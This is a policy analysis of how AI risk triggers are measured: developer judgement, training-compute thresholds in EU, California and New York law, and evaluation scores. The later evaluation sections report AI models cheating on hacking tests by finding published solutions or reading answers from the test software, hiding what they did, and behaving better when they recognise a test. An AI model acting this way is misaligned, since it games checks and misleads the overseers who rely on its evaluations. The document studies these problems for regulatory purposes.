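Developers have good reasons to avoid fixed numbers. Anthropic's first policy would have required stricter safeguards automatically once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later, the company concluded that those abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not justify the safeguards, and it changed the policy so that they would prompt more testing instead. If a law had fixed the original trigger, every developer would have had to adopt safeguards of little value. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up.

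Developers' judgement can also be stricter than a numerical threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it found such decisions "more subjective than we would like". A simple pass mark would not have required either developer to take these precautions.

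OpenAI now wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. These documents are based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

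Bank regulation also depends on judgement, particularly in Pillar 2, but the supervisor makes the final decision. Anthropic accepts that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Mengesha offers a less flattering explanation, which is that companies resist fixed triggers because vagueness leaves managers free to respond to competition and preserves bargaining power with regulators. Both explanations can be true of the same company, and an outsider can't tell which one accounts for a phrase such as "acceptable levels".

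The vagueness also causes problems for developers. Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' safeguards, which requires knowing what they are, and it expects to often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed far less to preventing a disaster when they were unsure where the danger began.

Mengesha proposes keeping the judgement but making it comparable across developers. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself. Each developer would then file, in a standard and dated form, what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Different developers' plans for the same emergency could then be compared, although some filings might be open only to the authority and the other participants.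 The filings would describe intentions, so only a drill or a real incident would show whether a developer followed its plan.

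## Training compute as a compliance metric

Developers' frameworks have no number in common, but the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all refer to training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at peak speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about 1,000 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

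### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The first starts from the model's design. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it stores what it learns in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a standard model, each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. With *P* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is:

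$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above it.

A model's parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to its training compute. The European Commission's worked examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and one with only 600 million that took 1.3 × 10²³, because it was trained on about 11 times as much text.

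The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (*N*), the time in seconds (*L*), each chip's peak speed (*H*) and the utilisation (*U*), which is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Suppose a developer trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 40% utilisation. The run would take about 66 days to reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator with access to the records could calculate the compute using both methods and question the developer if the results were far apart.

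Someone without the records has to guess some of the inputs. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates but assumed 30% utilisation would get 2.7 × 10²⁵. The first method can also give a wrong total. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that many newer models send each input through only some of their parts. If the large model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its true total would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, and using the advertised parameter count would overstate it tenfold.

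### What each law counts

Under the EU guidance, a developer should count all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. That includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and generating private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. The guidance excludes computing used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download.

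SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 combines the same threshold with a cost test. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also note the Act's rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent".

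| | EU guidance | SB 53 | RAISE Act (December 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100m of computing |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Not spelled out |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Earlier model that the developer builds on | Counts | Counts | Not spelled out |
| Parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned | A student of a covered model is itself covered |

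One model can therefore have several compute totals. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generated a third of the 70-billion-parameter model's training text, or 5 trillion tokens, and the developer discarded two tokens for every one it kept. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 15 trillion tokens, including the discarded ones, took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the smaller model's training run.

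| What the developer counts | Total for the 70-billion-parameter model | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| EU guidance, synthetic data kept private | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| EU guidance, synthetic data published | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The developer could bring the model below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, which would not change the model. The Commission has a practical reason for this exclusion, since later developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other text on the internet, but the result is still odd for a number that is supposed to describe the model.

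The difference could also matter in California. Under the EU guidance, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 4 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data, would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If California's regulators read SB 53 as excluding the synthetic data, the same model would fall below the law's 10²⁶ threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as first signed use the same FLOP threshold, but New York's additional cost test could exclude a model that California covers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70m. At that price, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $84m, so it would meet SB 53's threshold but fall short of the RAISE Act's $100m cost threshold. The gap would grow as chips improved. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so $100m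 would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at first and twice that about two years later.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune models so often that remeasuring compute each time would be burdensome. This simplification was reasonable in 2024, but it is less so now that developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run.

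### Who can check the figure

The developer has the best information about training compute. It plans a large run months ahead and pays for the chips, so it usually knows beforehand whether the model will cross the threshold. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must report the total compute to two significant figures and explain its method.

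The guidance allows an error of 30% because developers often estimate compute before training ends. A developer that estimates 9.0 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. It would have no duty to notify based on that estimate, although the Commission expects it to keep monitoring the total.

Checks by anyone other than the developer are weak so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them or to detect an undisclosed training run. The European Commission has at least had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff just before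 that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Cloud companies could provide a second source of evidence on training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that these companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. That would make compute easier to verify than most facts about a model. But the companies' records would show only chip-hours, so someone would still have to establish which hours went into which model. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside company can confirm its usage this way.

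The best public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Its list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but can't rule out. The newest models listed date from mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Of the 33 entries, Epoch labels nine high-precision and ten speculative, and it gives no figure for eight.

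When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One model in Meta's Llama 3 family used 6.3 × 10²⁴, the same as the smaller worked example above, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10²⁵. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both estimates were above the EU threshold, although the models' actual compute was below it.

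Epoch AI's wider database, *Data on AI Models*, allows for larger errors, describing "confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Such estimates are too imprecise to rank developers, but they can still show whether a very large model exceeds a regulatory threshold. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, so even a threefold overestimate would leave it 15 times above the EU line. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the EU line, but California's threshold falls within it.

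### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to choose which models deserve a closer look, though they do not claim that it measures danger. A regulator can know the figure before training starts, when test scores and user numbers don't yet exist, and calculating it costs little. Training with a lot of compute is also expensive, so rules based on compute apply to companies that can afford to comply and exempt most university groups and start-ups.

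The main argument for using training compute as a metric is that it predicts a model's capabilities. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if they malfunction or someone misuses them. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

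They sensibly conclude that the cruder the metric, the lighter the duties it should trigger. Crossing a compute threshold can require a developer to notify the government and test its model. The test results, which track risk more closely, should then determine most of the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform of that size may be harmless.

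Lawmakers already accept that the link between compute and risk varies by field. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an American rule on investment in Chinese AI companies that prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even a relatively small biological model might help someone design a pathogen.

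*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies three camps among researchers: those who favour compute thresholds if regulators design them well, those who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only together with other measures. Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that thresholds will soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited role as a filter. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure, but a filter must also keep catching the right models as technology changes, and the evidence on that point is less favourable.

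### How quickly a fixed line dates

Developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so they need less and less compute to reach the same capability. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year, and models with the abilities that originally worried lawmakers fall below it.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar ones. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about 3 times a year by tracking the cost of running open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The cost of running models is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them.

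The agreement between the three may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the yearly gain could be tenfold or more, and that changing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. The highest figure, 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI tracked how the least training compute needed to reach each level of ability fell over time. It got 60 times a year by weighting the levels by judgement and 16 times by taking the median.

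The table shows how much training compute would match the ability of a 10²⁵ FLOP model after one and two years at each rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The last figure is hard to believe, since a single A100 chip could perform that many operations in about 15 weeks. MIRI's rate may describe how fast followers catch up with a new ability rather than a pace that lasts for years. But even the lowest rate would undermine a fixed threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7m. After two years of threefold annual gains, an equally capable model would cost less than $1m, even if chip prices did not fall. The threshold would still cover the largest developers, whose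 runs keep growing, but would miss a small company that reached the same abilities later and more cheaply.

### Distillation and computing at the time of use

Distillation can produce a capable model below the threshold much sooner. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion private tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter student, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the private tokens takes 8 × 10²³. The total under the EU's rules is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ threshold, because the rules do not count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model.

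This gap already exists in practice. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, smaller relatives of its reasoning models, were probably all trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would at least know OpenAI from its larger models, but an unknown developer that distils another company's model is harder to catch. The New York rule on student models distilled from covered models would help only if someone could establish which model the student had learned from.

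A developer can also use more compute when running a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists the EU threshold, the revoked American order of 2023 and the emerging British code, and finds that none imposes a duty based on this compute. He suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a task needing a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might need one trained with only 10²⁴ if the smaller model used more compute on each answer.

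Heim and Koessler cite lower published estimates, in which improvements made after the main training run are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. On those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates date from 2023 and cover several techniques together, so they don't show how much training compute would match a given amount of extra computing at the time of use.

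Ansari also reports four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using an unusually large amount of compute for each answer. The EU's counting rules address much of the first three, because a developer must include its fine-tuning and the training behind any weights it reuses. More careful counting can't address the fourth, because the compute used for an answer depends on the model's users. They may change the setting from one question to the next, so there is no single figure for the model.

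Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is difficult to circumvent is only partly right. A developer that uses less training compute will get a weaker model if it keeps the same methods, but it may be able to avoid this by changing them.

### Whether the EU will move its line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation (ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

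LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Ansari listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September. In California, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

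The number of covered models is the strongest practical argument for raising the threshold. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The EU's evaluation unit, with a staff of 36, would then have roughly three to eight models per person. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would only postpone the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios) and over 200 by 2030.

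More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but whether to lower or raise it depends on its purpose. If lawmakers fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If they want to watch the most advanced models, it should rise as those models advance. The AI Act leans towards the second aim, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. Raising the threshold would fit that definition, but it would also exclude models that may be as dangerous as the ones lawmakers had in mind in 2023.

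### A trigger that resembles bank size

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that subjects anyone who exceeds it to more scrutiny. Such a threshold is a trigger in the sense used for banks. More training compute suggests more capability, but no amount of compute shows that a developer is acting safely.

Training compute does not measure how carefully a developer tests or secures its model. Two developers that each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP report the same number, even if one spends months testing the model and protects its weights from theft while the other does neither. Using half as much compute would lower the second developer's figure to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without improving its security.

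Under the EU's procedure for challenging the classification, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Good safeguards are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties that follow from classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

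The closest banking equivalent to training compute is a bank's size, which regulators also use to decide which firms get more scrutiny. A size threshold can miss a dangerous firm, as the American one did when it exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the liquidity coverage ratio. The capital ratio is a poor comparison because a bank can improve it by adding capital to absorb losses, whereas an AI developer's safeguards don't change its training compute figure. Proposals for risk-weighted compute attempt to include safeguards in the measure.

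Compute makes one kind of compliance, notification, easy to define. A developer that passes 10²⁵ FLOP and does not notify the Commission has broken the law, and the Commission can fine it. An outsider with good enough records could establish the breach without judging whether the model was dangerous.

Some proposed treaties would go further and turn compute into a ceiling that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which four set such limits:

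| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

Under a ceiling, a developer's compute would show whether it had complied. The proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban both of the worked examples, whereas Aguirre would regulate only the larger one and leave the 70-billion-parameter model alone. Like a trigger, a ceiling would become outdated as efficiency improved. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a treaty meant to hold AI at its present level of ability would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

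## Evaluation scores as a compliance metric

Lawmakers use training compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Evaluations measure this more directly. A tester gives the model a set of tasks and reports the percentage it completes. The score depends on the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, budgets and software used to run the model. Two honest testers can choose different setups and publish very different scores for the same model, so scores are harder to compare than capital ratios.

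### How a tester produces a score

To measure how well a model can break into computers, a tester chooses tasks and a setup. In a common type of task, called capture the flag, the tester hides a string of characters in a practice system and the model has to find it. The setup includes whether the model may search the internet and how many steps it may take. A tester who allows 50 steps instead of 200 will miss every success that takes more than 50.

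A tester also has to decide how many times to run each task. A language model's output is partly random, so it can solve a task once and fail it the next time. If a model solves each task in half of its attempts, the tester will report a score of about 50% with one attempt per task, but about 97% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds. Both figures are correct, but the first matters more if one failed attempt would alert the defenders, and the second if an attacker can keep trying.

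The last step is grading the model's answers. A program can check an answer that is a string of characters, but an essay or a research plan needs a human or a second AI model to grade it, and graders disagree. A correct string is also weak evidence of the model's ability if it found the string on a website.

### How far chance can move a score

If a model completes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% interval around its score is roughly:

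$$p \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model passes 80% of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and a margin of one point would take more than 6,000. A capital ratio has no sampling error, because a bank adds up all its loans instead of drawing a sample.

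Comparing two models is harder still. If one scores 80% and another 85%, each on a different set of 200 tasks, the margin on the difference is about 7.4 points, so the five-point gap may be due to chance. Giving both models the same tasks can help. If the higher-scoring model solves 12 tasks that the other fails and fails two that the other solves, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points and the gap is probably real. If those counts were 35 and 25, the gap would still be five points but the margin would be 7.6.

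All this assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are 40 groups of five near-copies, and the model solves either all or none of each group, there are only 40 independent results, and the margin of error on a score of 80% grows to 12 points.

Developers can also exploit chance if a duty begins at a fixed score. Suppose stricter safeguards become compulsory at 80%, and a model would complete 83% of all possible tasks of the type tested. On a fresh set of 200 tasks, it would score below 80% about 11% of the time. A developer that could try five such sets and report the lowest score would avoid the duty about 44% of the time.

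Many researchers don't report this error. In 2025 a team led by Andrew Bean at Oxford reviewed 445 benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models, and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that created it, tests leading models under two setups. In the standard setup, every model has the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. In the adapted setup, the model developer's software also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

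*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one. The setup can also reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.7% in the table in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model without naming the setup. Both figures presumably come from the adapted setup.

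ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, which differ only in the setup and in how much reasoning the tester allowed:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

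The reasoning setting hardly affects the score on the adapted setup, but it changes the score by up to 45 points on the standard one, where a little reasoning did worse than none. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so small differences in the table may be noise.

OpenAI had complained before about the standard setup, under which its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* contrasts ARC's deliberately generic software with the software that commercial developers tune to each model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without developers' own settings keeps the comparison fair. Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things about the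 model.

Readers can overestimate a model's improvement when they compare scores from different setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes press reports, including its own, that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement, but 55 percentage points rather than 92.

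ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted results, much as banks with internal models must also publish their RWA under the standard method. A safety regulator would need both, because the standard result is better for comparing developers, but the adapted one is closer to what a customer or an attacker could get out of the model. If a duty began at 80%, a developer would much prefer the regulator to use the 70.3% result, which falls below that threshold.

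### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

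That gap is also uncertain. An earlier round in October used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about as small, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. Hand grading suits the job better than an automatic check, but it takes so much work that testers can grade only a few tasks.

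*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests three reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

Combining benchmarks doesn't solve this, because an index also depends on what goes into it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, scored GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 on the whole index (166 to 164) but below it on software engineering (164 to 167). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used a separate set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They also ranked OpenAI's newest model first overall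 but judged it bad at software engineering. A regulator worried about a single danger such as automated hacking would learn little from either overall figure.

Reviewers have found weaknesses in many of the underlying tests. Bean's team concluded that the tasks and scoring methods of many benchmarks undermined their designers' claims about safety or about abilities such as reasoning. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Eight is a small sample, but a regulator could not assume that a well-known benchmark was sound.

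### Contamination and cheating

A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may find them during the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize guards against the first problem by reporting top scores only on unpublished tasks. It also compares results on public and unpublished tasks. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the benchmark, it accepts a score only if the two results are within three percentage points of each other, since a program that does much better on the public tasks has probably learned them. Testing a commercial model still requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers, and ARC Prize concedes that some may leak despite agreements not to keep them.

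An AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, can get information during a test that it should not have. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". One of its examples involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent that finds the published fix can pass without being able to fix the bug itself.

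Cheating can badly inflate a score if graders don't check for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. In the other passes, they used methods such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the testing software. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating even when given the strictest warning.

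NIST had earlier detected cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. In Kouremetis's unwarned runs, cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs and 37% of all passes. Differences in models and internet access may explain much of the gap, and NIST warns that its figures cover only the cheating its tool detected, not how often the models cheated. But a reader who saw only the 0.3% and 37% figures would also not know that the first is a share of runs and the second a share of passes.

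The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if the model leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to search for such actions, but the monitor may miss some, so the institute treats the results as lower bounds. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, but probably not that between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The institute's staff check its published capability results by hand to make sure cheating has not affected them.

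Asking the models is no substitute for such checks, because the institute found that they did not always disclose what they had done. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), the tester instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, and software records when a model takes one. This removes much of the graders' disagreement about the planted shortcuts, though a model could still find one that nobody planted.

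### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The laboratory readings were accurate but were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, whether or not anyone intended it. Test tasks often look artificial, which can make them easier to recognise.

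Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 20% otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a cheating rate of 2.9%, while customers will see a rate close to 20%. A larger sample would only make the 2.9% more precise. When testers measure a dangerous ability, a model may do less than it could, so the score is only a lower bound on that ability. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but they can't easily prove that a model believed the tasks were real work.

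### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and an international network of these institutes has run joint exercises to see how closely their methods agree. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text.

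The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safeguards. Singapore led a larger group that tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Both human annotators and an AI judge graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm, so a low safety score in one language could reflect weak safeguards or a poor judge.

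The third exercise moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. In the fraud and leak tests, participants ran two models as agents in nine languages and used two others as judges. Human annotators then graded the results. The participants were more interested in the problems of testing than in the models' scores.

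These exercises resemble the Basel Committee's comparison of how banks rated the same borrowers, but they don't yet produce the same kind of result. The Committee could estimate how many percentage points the banks' disagreements might add to a capital ratio. When institutes test in different languages, their results may differ because of the model, the translation, the judge or the annotators. In a closer equivalent, ten institutes would test one model on the same English tasks, first with their own setups and then with a common one. If their scores ranged from 60% to 80% in the first round and from 68% to 72% in the second, most of the disagreement would have come from differences between their setups.

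The protocol so far consists of advice on method. After the language exercise, the participants recommended adapting translations to the local culture, giving human annotators clearer instructions, and testing the AI judge's prompt before relying on it. No institute has to follow this advice, and the network has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's grades.

### Capability scores and safety scores

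Most of the scores above measure capability, or what a model can do. Safety scores measure how often a model behaves badly or its safeguards fail. A regulator should not add the two together, because a high capability score is a reason for more scrutiny, while a good safety score is a reason for less. A weak model with no safeguards may be harmless because it lacks dangerous knowledge.

Developers also have different incentives for capability and safety scores. They like to advertise high capability, but if a dangerous ability triggers costly duties, they benefit from testing for it half-heartedly. A capability score therefore suits a trigger, provided that someone other than the developer tries hard to bring out the model's full abilities. A safety score is better suited to a minimum requirement.

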